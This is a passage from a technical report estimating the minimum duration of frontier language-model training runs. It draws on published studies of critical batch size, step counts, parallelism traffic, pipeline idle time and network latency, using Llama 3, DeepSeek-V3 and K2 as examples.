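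Serving users takes another large share of a developer's chips. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and other research compute and $2.7 billion for running its models. Users need the serving chips every day, so a developer can't easily borrow them for a few weeks of faster training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of research summaries, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which makes those chips harder to spare.

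Adding chips during a run makes longer runs more attractive. In the 2022 model, a growing budget gives a developer a strong reason to wait for a bigger cluster, which shortens the optimal run to 6.5 months. Emberson and Edelman left growing budgets out of their main estimate because they think developers can, with some engineering effort, connect newly bought chips to a run in progress. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster that grew at that pace would be a third larger by the end of a three-month run.

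Growing budgets still matter somewhat in that case. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation in which the developer can add chips during the run but must keep the algorithms chosen at the start. With their 2022 inputs, the optimal run length is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 for a constant budget. Chips added late in the run have to use the old algorithms, so a developer who expects to add many chips gains more by waiting for better algorithms before starting.

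The same calculation gives 4.7 months if, each year, algorithms improve by a factor of six, hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 and budgets triple, which is how fast Epoch AI says OpenAI's compute spending is growing. Without the option of adding chips, it gives 3.8 months. Both results are close to outsiders' estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, but the inputs are so uncertain that this agreement only weakly supports the model.

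## How many steps must follow one another

Larger batches let DeepSeek-V3 train in about a quarter as many steps as Llama 3 405B. But each further increase in batch size saves fewer steps, so reaching a given loss takes a minimum number of steps, no matter how many chips share each step.

### Why larger batches help less and less

Each training step uses a batch of sampled text to estimate the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could train on. Each sequence pulls the weights partly in a direction that helps with text in general and partly in one that helps only with that sequence. Averaging over more sequences cancels more of the sequence-specific pulls. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error.

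When batches are small, the error in the gradient estimate is much larger than the true gradient, and each step moves the weights only slightly. Two of these steps in a row make about as much progress as one step with twice the batch size and step size, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps and wastes almost no computation.

When batches are very large, the gradient estimate is already close to the true gradient, so quadrupling the batch would produce nearly the same update. The optimizer can't compensate by taking a much larger step, because the gradient describes the slope of the loss at the current weights, and that slope changes as the weights move.

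In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 610 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They tuned the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, for each batch size. With 252 sequences per batch, the final validation loss was 2.563. A batch four times as large needed a quarter of the steps and raised the loss slightly, to 2.592. A batch 32 times as large raised the loss to 2.891.

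### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived an estimate of where the benefit fades. Let G be the true gradient and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, which describes how much they vary. The average over a batch of B independent examples then has covariance Σ/B. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. If the optimizer moves the weights by ε times the estimated gradient, the expected loss afterwards is approximately

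> L − ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

L is the loss before the step, and ε|G|² is the progress from moving downhill. GᵀHG is the curvature along the gradient, which limits how far even a perfectly accurate step can usefully go. The last term, tr(HΣ)/B, is the effect of gradient noise and the only term that a larger batch reduces.

Choosing the ε that minimizes this expression gives the largest expected improvement for a given batch size:

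> improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise/B)
>
> B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

B_noise is the gradient noise scale, and the maximum improvement is what a step with the true gradient would achieve. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum. Doubling a batch that is a tenth of the noise scale increases the improvement per step by 83%, while doubling one that is ten times the noise scale increases it by less than 5%.

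Calculating H for a large model would be expensive, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly measured a simpler quantity, which assumes the same curvature in every direction:

> B_simple = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

The noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It tends to grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays roughly the same. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger model should have a larger noise scale only because it reaches a lower loss.

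The researchers compared B_simple with the batch size at which training became inefficient, on tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. B_simple was usually within a factor of ten of this limit. For a small LSTM, an older type of language model, the limit was about 700 tokens early in training and about 100,000 for the whole run.

OpenAI also mentioned the noise scale in its GPT-3 report, but the measure appears to work poorly for more recent language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise scale and the usable batch size for two OLMo models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the usable batch size, and for the larger model the two followed different trends during training. The derivation of the noise scale assumes plain gradient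 descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. The noise scale therefore explains why the usable batch size has a limit, but developers have to find that limit by experiment.

### Trading compute for steps

The same derivation shows how many steps larger batches save over a whole run. If a batch of size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the maximum progress per step, then matching one perfect step takes 1 + B_noise/B steps. Treating the noise scale as constant, and calling it B_crit, gives

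> S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)
>
> E = B × S = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss, and E is the number of examples, or tokens for a language model. S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of tokens with a very small one. Their ratio, E_min/S_min, is the critical batch size, B_crit. Subtracting 1 from S/S_min and from E/E_min and multiplying the results gives the trade-off in one line:

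> (S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

| Batch size (multiple of B_crit) | Steps (multiple of S_min) | Tokens and compute (multiple of E_min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each chip's work per step, and the time per step, stay the same. Going from a quarter of the critical batch size to the critical batch size then takes four times as many chips, shortens the run by 60% and uses 1.6 times the compute. Another fourfold increase in chips shortens the run by only 37.5% and uses 2.5 times the compute. At ten times the critical batch size, the run uses 5.5 times the compute it used at the critical batch size and takes 55% of the time, and no batch size can bring that time below 50%.

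Bergsma and colleagues found that the curve described the trade-off fairly well for language models across several model sizes and target losses, except at very small batch sizes. According to the curve, shrinking the batch always saves tokens, but in practice AdamW does worse below a certain size. This matters little to a developer who wants the largest usable batch.

A different model of the loss also implies a minimum number of steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) models the loss as a constant plus three terms, which shrink as the model, the batch and the number of steps grow, respectively. An unlimited batch removes only the batch term, so the run still needs enough steps to make the step term small.

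### Longer runs allow larger batches

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the critical batch size of language models as a function of the loss alone. This implies that any two models at the same loss could use the same batch size. Bergsma and colleagues later found that the relation holds only if the model size, or the ratio of tokens to parameters, stays fixed. The number of training tokens matters more.

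Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. They trained models with 85 million, 151 million, 302 million, 604 million and 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, with batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each. For each model, they set a target loss using a batch of 256 sequences, then counted the steps other batch sizes needed to reach it. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, so they did not have to fix the length of a run in advance.

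The researchers defined the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more tokens than it would under ideal scaling. When they trained the 302-million-parameter model on about a quarter to four times the standard amount of data, the critical batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.47, so four times the data allowed a batch almost twice as large. When they kept the data at about 3 billion tokens and varied the model size, the critical batch size grew with model size to the power of only 0.087.

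Changing the sequence length between 512 and 4,096 tokens made little difference to the critical batch size, and deepening a model had about the same effect as widening it. There is also a theoretical reason for the weak effect of model size. With suitable initial weights, very wide networks of different widths follow nearly the same path during training, so they should benefit equally from larger batches. Still, if the exponent of 0.087 held from 1.2 billion to 405 billion parameters, the critical batch size would grow about 1.7-fold.

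Bergsma and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. They trained hundreds of models, with up to 3.3 billion parameters, on a different data set and with a learning rate that fell to zero. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens were needed to reach a given loss. The critical batch size grew as the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.46 in their small-scale runs, and to the power of about 0.5 when they included all runs. The close agreement between two different set-ups is good evidence that the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, at least at these scales.

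A run with four times as many tokens can therefore use batches twice as large, which lets more chips share the work of each step. It still needs about twice as many steps, and these must follow one another.

### Extrapolating to 15 trillion tokens

Applying the result of Zhang and colleagues to a frontier run requires care with units. Their formula is

> critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

According to a caption, D, the number of training tokens, is in billions. For 30 billion tokens, the formula would then give a batch size of 113, but the table lists 2,833. The table's values match the formula only if D is in millions, and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. With these units, training on 15 trillion tokens gives a batch size of about 54,000 sequences, or 28 million tokens. With D in billions, the batch size would be only about 1 million tokens.

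Others have read the formula as using tokens on both sides. *Power Lines* quotes it in this form, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. By coincidence, the mistake has little effect, making the batch about 29% too large at any scale, which gives 36 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion. The second paper also reduced the result by 20% for safety and rounded it down to a power of two, which more than offset the error in most cases.

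The 28 million figure is the batch that needs 20% extra data. The critical batch size in the table of multiples above needs twice the minimum. By the same curve, it is about five times as large, or roughly 140 million tokens. A model that needs 15 trillion tokens with small batches would then need:

- about 640,000 steps and 18 trillion tokens with batches of 28 million;
- about 210,000 steps and 30 trillion tokens with batches of 140 million;
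- about 130,000 steps and 75 trillion tokens with batches of 560 million;
- about 120,000 steps and 165 trillion tokens with batches of 1.4 billion.

The minimum is about 107,000 steps. The larger batches would require far more text than the original run used, or repeating the same text many times, so the options with 75 trillion tokens or more are probably impractical even with unlimited chips.

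The longest runs in the study used about 25 billion tokens, so the figures for 15 trillion are extrapolated by a factor of 600. Small differences in the exponent matter over that range. Raising it from 0.46 to 0.53, while leaving the predicted batch size for a 25-billion-token run unchanged, would make the batch for a 15-trillion-token run about 1.6 times as large.

The study's alternative formulas give another reason for caution. For 15 trillion tokens, the formula for 10% extra data gives a batch of 29 million tokens, and the one for 50% gives 22 million. They cannot both be right, since accepting more extra data must allow a larger batch. The minimum number of steps is an extrapolation even for the small models. The curve fitted to the 1.2-billion-parameter model has a minimum of about 3,900 steps, but it gives about 6,500 at the largest batch size tested.

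Formulas for the best batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, also diverge. Schaipp lists several. The formula in that paper and the one it calls Step-Law both give a batch size of about 19 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion tokens, while one from an early DeepSeek model gives 100 million. For a run of 10 billion tokens, these formulas differ by only about a factor of two.

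Schaipp also calculates how far a developer can move from the best batch size without wasting more than 5% of the compute. The largest batch in this range is about four times the smallest. If the range is centred on 19 million tokens, its upper end is about 38 million, and a 15-trillion-token run at that batch size would take about 400,000 steps.

### How the K2 Team chose its batch size

Developers cannot repeat a frontier run at several batch sizes to find the best one. *K2-Horizon* explains how the K2 Team chose the batch size for its 375-billion-parameter flagship. The team first aimed for batches of 67 million tokens (8,192 sequences of 8,192 tokens) because DeepSeek-V3 had used about 63 million for a run of similar length. At 67 million tokens per step, the flagship's 15.1 trillion tokens would have taken 225,000 steps.

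The team then tested this target on small dense models with 61 layers and widths of 512, 640 and 768. It reduced the batch in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens, following *Power Lines*, which gave batches of 1.4 million, 1.7 million and 2.1 million tokens. It compared each with a batch about half as large, choosing the best of nine learning rates in every case.

| Width of the test model | Scaled-down batch (tokens) | Change in training loss from halving it | Change in validation loss |
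|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4 million | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| 640 | 1.7 million | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| 768 | 2.1 million | −3.4% | −0.4% |

On the strength of these tests, the team halved the target to 34 million tokens, which doubled the number of steps to 450,000.

The evidence for the smaller batch is weaker than the training losses suggest. Validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, is a better guide to what a model has learned, and it improved by about 1% or less at two widths and not at all at the third. The tests also relied on square-root scaling across a very large difference in run length. The choice was still reasonable for a team with a fixed cluster. If the chips are busy at either batch size, halving the batch roughly halves the time per step, so reaching a lower loss takes little extra time.

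The extrapolated curve from the previous section implies that a run with batches of 67 million tokens would reach the flagship's loss in about 270,000 steps instead of 450,000, but would use 19% more tokens. A rival with far more chips would probably accept that tradeoff if each step took no longer despite the larger batch.

The team's four mid-sized models show even more clearly that published step counts are not minimums. Each trained on about 22 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million, which took 1.1 million steps. Scaling the flagship's batch size of 34 million in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens would give batches of about 40 million and half as many steps. The team says its final recipes also reflect training budgets and practical constraints.

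### Starting small and enlarging the batch

The usable batch size also changes during a run. Merrill and colleagues measured it directly by taking saved checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continuing training from each at several batch sizes. They trained each branch on 2 billion tokens and looked for the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller ones. This takes much less compute than a full run at each batch size.

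In both models, the limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The last 7B checkpoint came after about 2 trillion tokens of training, which is much closer to frontier length than the runs of Zhang and colleagues. Their formula gives a limit of about 11 million tokens for a run of 2 trillion.

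Because the limit levels off, it is unclear how many steps longer runs would need. If the limit stays at 17 million tokens, a run of 15 trillion would need about 890,000 steps, close to Llama 3 405B's actual count. If it instead grows with the square root of the number of tokens, it would reach about 46 million, and the run would need about 330,000 steps. The method may underestimate the limit, though, because at 17 million tokens per batch a branch gets only about 120 steps to recover from the change. The researchers note that a longer window could give a higher limit.

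A limit that rises early in training suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later, a schedule called batch-size warmup. Merrill and colleagues tested it by pretraining the 1B model on 608 billion tokens, then mid-training it on 50 billion. The warmup run started with 1,024 sequences per batch, switched to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. Two other runs each kept one batch size throughout pretraining.

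| Batch size in pretraining (sequences) | Steps, including mid-training | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 157,000 | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 4,096 | 39,000 | 2.596 | 2.551 |

Warmup cut the number of steps by 43% and gave a slightly lower loss. Using large batches from the start cut the number of steps by 75%, which makes that run at least as relevant to a developer who wants to finish quickly. Its final loss was 0.002 higher than that of the small-batch run, within the tolerance of 0.01 that the researchers used to find the limit. Its error measure on a test based on question-answering benchmarks was about 2% higher. Each schedule was run only once, so these small differences could be due to chance.

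Batch-size warmup helps only if it lets a run later use a larger batch than it could otherwise tolerate. It does not reduce the number of steps compared with using the largest batch throughout. A frontier recipe that already uses warmup, or already spends most of its tokens at the full batch size, would therefore not get the 43% saving again.

Theory also predicts a limited benefit from adjusting the batch size during a run. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the ideal batch size grows with the square root of the noise scale. Following this rule moves the trade-off curve closer to the minimum steps and tokens but leaves both minimums unchanged. They predicted an improvement of only about 4% for an image classifier. The measured benefit was larger, and at large batch sizes the minimum number of steps seemed to fall, which the theory does not explain.

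### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

The formulas for critical batch size come from runs with Adam or AdamW, and a different optimizer could change the limit. The main candidate is Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. Muon adjusts each update to have roughly equal strength in all the directions the matrix can change. Schaipp cites Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) as evidence that Muon allows larger batches, but leaves refitting the scaling law for Muon to future work. Doubling the usable batch would halve the number of steps if the token count stayed the same, but without a refitted law, the reduction for a 15-trillion-token run is unknown.

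The evidence is more detailed for hypersphere optimization, which keeps the weight matrices at a fixed length during training. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training one small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 for batches up to 1 million tokens and by 0.004 at 2 million, so the whole range appears to be below the critical batch size.

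This result is better than would be expected from the AdamW and Adam studies. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens for 10.4 billion tokens of data. Their curve implies that raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens would require around 40% more data to reach the same loss. A loss difference of 0.004 corresponds to only 2% or 3% of the data under the scaling law that Schaipp uses to convert loss into compute.

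Some of the gap may come from differences in the models, data and tuning, since the paper includes no measurement of Adam under the same conditions. If the usable batch were also at least twice as large in a run of 15 trillion tokens, the run would need at most half as many steps, but the test was about 1,400 times shorter.

### The range of step counts

The table below applies these results to a run that would need 15 trillion tokens at an efficient batch size. The rows based on small experiments are extrapolations, while the K2 and DeepSeek rows use batch sizes from production runs of about that length.

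| Basis for the batch size | Batch (million tokens) | Tokens used (trillion) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues, if the limit stays level | 17 | 15 | 890,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20% extra data | 28 | 18 | 640,000 |
| The K2 Team's flagship | 34 | 15 | 450,000 |
| Schaipp, upper end of the 5% range | 38 | 15.8 | 410,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 15 | 240,000 |
| Curve from Zhang and colleagues, twice the data | 140 | 30 | 210,000 |
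| Same curve, unlimited batch | no limit | no limit | 107,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the most useful row for a rival because it shows that a large model can train successfully in about 240,000 steps, though not how much data smaller batches would have saved. Going below 200,000 steps with AdamW would probably take more than twice the data, and getting close to 100,000 would take an unrealistic amount. The extrapolated minimum could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

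Changing the batch size of a known recipe requires changing other settings, and researchers differ on how. Merrill and colleagues raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, while Bergsma and colleagues found that adjusting the weight decay instead usually worked better. A rival that copies the recipe exactly avoids the risk of choosing these settings badly but must run the original number of steps.

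A rival could also change the model itself. *Power Lines* calculates that if the time per step did not depend on model size, larger models trained on fewer tokens would reach a chosen loss soonest. They need fewer steps but more compute in total. In practice, a larger model often has more layers, which must run one after another, so whether this option saves time depends on how quickly the chips can complete each step. Each second of step time adds 2.8 days to a run of 240,000 steps and 11.6 days to a run of a million.

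## How short a single step can be

At Llama 3 405B's pace of 6.2 seconds per step, a million steps take 72 days. A rival that copies a recipe exactly has to run every step, so it can save time only by making each step shorter. Adding chips shortens steps at first, because each chip has less arithmetic to do. But the data each chip exchanges with the others shrinks more slowly, or not at all, so the exchange eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

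### What the chips send each other

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for how much data each form of parallelism moves in one step. The table lists them for a job divided n ways, where N is the number of parameters, b is the batch size in tokens and L is the number of layers. The model's width, d, is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.

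| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | Numbers moved per step, all chips together |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all the weights | 2N(n − 1) |
| Tensor | Partial results within every layer | 4bLd(n − 1) |
| Pipeline | Results passed to the next block of layers | 2bd(n − 1) |
| Expert | Tokens' data on the way to their experts | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

In the first three rows, total traffic grows almost in proportion to n. Each chip or group of chips therefore handles about the same amount of traffic as more are added, while its share of the arithmetic falls to 1/n.

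Each copy of the model must exchange a full set of gradients whether it has processed a thousand tokens or a million, so data-parallel traffic depends on the number of parameters and not on the batch size. In the other three forms of parallelism, traffic is proportional to the batch size and the width. The arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width halves the tensor-parallel traffic per unit of arithmetic.

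Developers can slow the growth of tensor-parallel traffic by splitting the weight matrices along both rows and columns, so that the total grows only with the square root of n. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that a very large cluster moves the least data when tensor parallelism grows with the square root of the number of chips, and data and pipeline parallelism each grow with the fourth root.

The formula for expert parallelism assumes that each token goes to one expert per layer. If it goes to k experts, a chip sends each of its tokens to at most k other chips, however large the group is. For this reason, *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) concludes that expert-parallel groups can be much larger than tensor-parallel ones. The paper also calculates that storing only a slice of the weights on each chip, as the K2 Team did, moves 1.5 times as much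 data as ordinary data parallelism, and more if the chips process their share of the batch in several portions and collect the weights again for each.

### When sending takes longer than computing

During training, each copy of Llama 3 405B was spread over 128 GPUs, so each GPU was responsible for about 3.2 billion weights. If a GPU receives a 4-byte gradient and a 2-byte updated weight for each of them, it takes in 19 gigabytes per step. At its network speed of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, this takes about 0.4 seconds of a 6.2-second step, and much of it can happen during the arithmetic of the backward pass.

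Adding more copies leaves the 0.4 seconds unchanged and shortens the arithmetic. The two are equal when

> tokens per copy = (bytes per weight × chip speed) ÷ (6 × network speed)

The model's size cancels out because gradient traffic and arithmetic both grow in proportion to it. With 6 bytes per weight and Meta's 400 trillion FLOP per second, each copy of the model needs 8,000 tokens, or about one sequence, for the arithmetic to take as long as the gradient traffic. Meta could therefore in principle split its batch of 2,048 sequences across 2,048 copies, on 262,000 GPUs, before gradient traffic took longer than the arithmetic.

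Tensor parallelism reaches its limit much sooner on the same network. One layer of Llama 3 405B needs about 19 billion operations per token, which eight GPUs complete in 6 microseconds. Each GPU also receives about 230 kilobytes of partial results per token. Receiving them takes 0.5 microseconds over the links inside an H100 server, which carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, but 4.6 microseconds over the network between servers. With 16 GPUs, the arithmetic would take only 3 microseconds, but the traffic for each GPU would hardly change. A tensor-parallel group that extended beyond one server would therefore spend more time exchanging data than computing.

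Moving data within a chip takes time too. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 299 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that square matrices need about 900 rows and columns to keep the chip busy. Dividing a step among more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, and when the pieces are below that size, each chip spends time waiting for data from its own memory.

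### Idle time in the pipeline

Pipeline parallelism moves little data, but it leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

> (stages − 1) ÷ (V × M)

Each stage is a set of chips that holds some of the layers, and M is the number of portions the batch is split into. With 16 stages, the last stage waits while the first portion passes through the other 15, then works on M portions. V is the number of separate blocks of layers in each stage. If V is 8, each stage holds eight short blocks from different depths of the model instead of one long block, which cuts the wait to an eighth but makes the stages pass on results about eight times as often.

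Meta used 16 stages with about eight layers in each, so V, the number of blocks per stage, could be at most 8. Each copy of the model processed 32 sequences per step on 8,192 GPUs and 16 on 16,384 GPUs. If V was 8 and each portion was one sequence, idle time was 6% of working time (15/256) on 8,192 GPUs and 12% on 16,384. With one block per stage, it would have been 47% and 94%.

A newer schedule can remove all the idle time. In the backward pass, the earlier layers need only the gradients of their outputs, so the chips can calculate the gradients of the weights later, when they would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this needs about twice as much memory and at least 31 portions for 16 stages. Meta's smaller cluster had enough sequences per copy for 31 portions, but its larger one did not.

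The Llama 3 formula works only if there are at least as many portions as stages. With fewer portions, a step can't be shorter than the time one sequence takes to pass through all the layers. In Meta's layout, only the eight GPUs that hold a given layer can work on a sequence at one time. A sequence of 8,192 tokens needs 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP. At the average speed Meta reports, eight GPUs take 6.2 seconds to do this, which is as long as the whole step.

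This average includes idle time, so the GPUs run faster than it while they are working. If they were idle 12% of the time, a sequence would take about 5.6 seconds. Running more copies of the model with fewer sequences each could therefore have shortened Meta's step by only about a tenth, even with 262,000 GPUs. To shorten it much more, Meta would have had to put more GPUs on each sequence, either by enlarging the tensor-parallel groups or by splitting each sequence among GPUs, as it did later in the run for sequences of 131,072 tokens.

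### Doubling Llama 3's cluster

When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilization fell from 43% to 41%. Each GPU slowed from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so the whole cluster became 1.86 times as fast instead of twice as fast. At these speeds, the arithmetic for the full run would take 125 days on the smaller cluster and 67 on the larger one.

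Meta attributes the 7% drop in speed per GPU to the smaller batch in each copy of the model. Under the assumptions above, extra idle time in the pipeline would account for about 5 percentage points of that drop. If each further doubling of the number of GPUs reduced speed per GPU by only 7%, 16 times as many GPUs would cut the step from 6.2 seconds to about 0.5. But Meta could not have reached 0.5 seconds by adding copies, because a single sequence already takes more than five seconds to pass through the model.

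Efficiency is easier to maintain in weak scaling, where the batch grows with the cluster. Fan and colleagues tested this from 4,096 to 12,288 GB300 GPUs and kept 98% efficiency. Weak scaling does not help a developer who keeps the original batch size.

On a much smaller scale, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports a test of a 7-billion-parameter model with the batch fixed at about 4 million tokens. Going from 16 to 256 A100 GPUs raised the speed 14-fold, from 55,000 to 775,000 tokens per second, while utilization fell from 53% to 46%. Even with 256 GPUs, each one had about 16,000 tokens per step, compared with 1,024 in Llama 3's larger configuration, so this test did not come close to the same limits.

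### The network behind the run

The cluster that trained Llama 3 had less network bandwidth per GPU between its pods than within them. Each pod had 192 racks of 16 GPUs, and all 3,072 GPUs in a pod could communicate at full speed. Eight pods made up the cluster of 24,000 GPUs, of which the run used at most 16,384. The links between pods had an oversubscription ratio of 1:7, so if every GPU sent data to another pod at once, each would get only a seventh of its normal network speed.

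Meta used the network's longest connections for data parallelism, which tolerates delays because chips can fetch weights and combine gradients in the background. A pod fits exactly 24 copies of the model at 128 GPUs each, so pipeline traffic can also stay inside a pod.

Even if all the gradient traffic crossed between pods at a seventh of full speed, it would take 2.7 seconds, which fits into a 6.2-second step but not a two-second one. A rival that wants much shorter steps therefore needs a better network as well as more chips.

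### Clusters of 100,000 chips

For Llama 4, Meta built a network that could link more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that latency, the delay before a message arrives, is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone as between two GPUs in the same rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta reduced the oversubscription between zones from 1:7 to 1:2.8 and used the same ratio between buildings. At that ratio, the gradient exchange calculated for Llama 3 would take at most 1.1 seconds.

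Meta also replaced much of the communication software. Nvidia's standard library copies data through intermediate buffers, and the sender has to wait for the receiver to confirm that it has room for more. These waits add substantial delay on long connections. Meta's version moves data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. For some exchanges, Meta replaced the usual ring, in which data passes through every participant in turn, with methods that need far fewer rounds. Among 128 participants, a ring needs 127 rounds to collect everyone's data, while a method that doubles the amount collected each round needs seven.

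These changes shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% compared with Nvidia's library. A 12% reduction in every step would shorten a 60-day run to about 53 days. This compares two pieces of software, so it does not show how much time a cluster of 100,000 GPUs saves over one of 16,000.

### A model of the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to calculate how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months, with no limit on the number of chips. Their simplified model has two weight matrices per layer and leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter, following a rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The simplest version of the calculation also assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, and chips that never fail.

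Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with twice the parameters also needs twice the tokens, so the compute quadruples. If the batch size stays the same, the number of steps doubles, and each step has to take half as long for the run to finish in the same time. Larger runs therefore need more chips and have less time for each step.

The first limit comes from bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection or a memory can move per second. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* used simulations to search through ways of dividing the work among GPUs, and counted a run as efficient if its utilization was at least 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100 servers, runs stopped being efficient at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models was higher on the older A100, at 3 × 10^28, because the H100 improved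 arithmetic speed more than bandwidth. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 3 is almost 60 times lower than the H100 limit for dense models.

The second limit, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, comes from latency and is much harder to get around, because extra chips no longer shorten the run. When bandwidth is the constraint, extra chips still help, though less and less efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization in that case to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so halving the duration takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips.

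### The shortest run for a given amount of compute

The same relations also give the shortest duration for a fixed amount of compute. In the simple version, both limits on compute grow with the square of the time available, so the shortest duration grows with the square root of the compute. A run with a hundredth of the compute can therefore finish in a tenth of the time.

The formula for the bandwidth limit also implies that an efficient step takes at least about an eighth of a second. Each server handles one layer, or part of one, and must process about 200 portions of the batch, twice the number of layers, to keep the pipeline full. Each portion needs six matrix multiplications, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so each server performs about 1,200 per step. The smallest multiplication that keeps an eight-GPU H100 server busy takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A larger batch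 lets more chips share the step but does not change this minimum.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Steps | Shortest efficient run | H100s needed | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 1.4 million | 2.1 days | 56,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 4.6 million | 6.6 days | 180,000 | 4.6 hours |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 14 million | 21 days | 560,000 | 14 hours |

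These step counts are high because batches of 4 million tokens are small by current standards. With Llama 3's batches of 16.8 million tokens, the efficient durations fall to about half a day, 1.6 days and 5 days, and the number of chips quadruples. The latency limits fall in the same proportion as the durations.

The durations are uncertain by a factor of roughly three to ten, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their limits on compute to be right only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Most of their simplifications are optimistic. The table also assumes that chips run at close to their peak speed, while Llama 3's GPUs averaged about 41% of it.

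An eighth of a second is also about 50 times shorter than Llama 3's step on 16,384 GPUs. To reach it, a developer would have to divide the batch into portions of about 600 tokens, each much shorter than one sequence, and pass them through a pipeline with a stage for every layer. Meta divided the work far less finely, and none of the measurements above come from a setup like this.

### The latency floor

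The latency limit is easier to calculate for a particular model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes that chips must exchange results after each of the two matrix multiplications in a layer, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. However many chips there are, the step must then last at least

> 4 × layers × delay per exchange

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange. They found that even a very small matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, mostly to start and finish the operation, and they allow about the same again for the network. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and needs 504 exchanges in a row, four per layer, so each step takes at least 4.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a million steps would take 1.3 hours.

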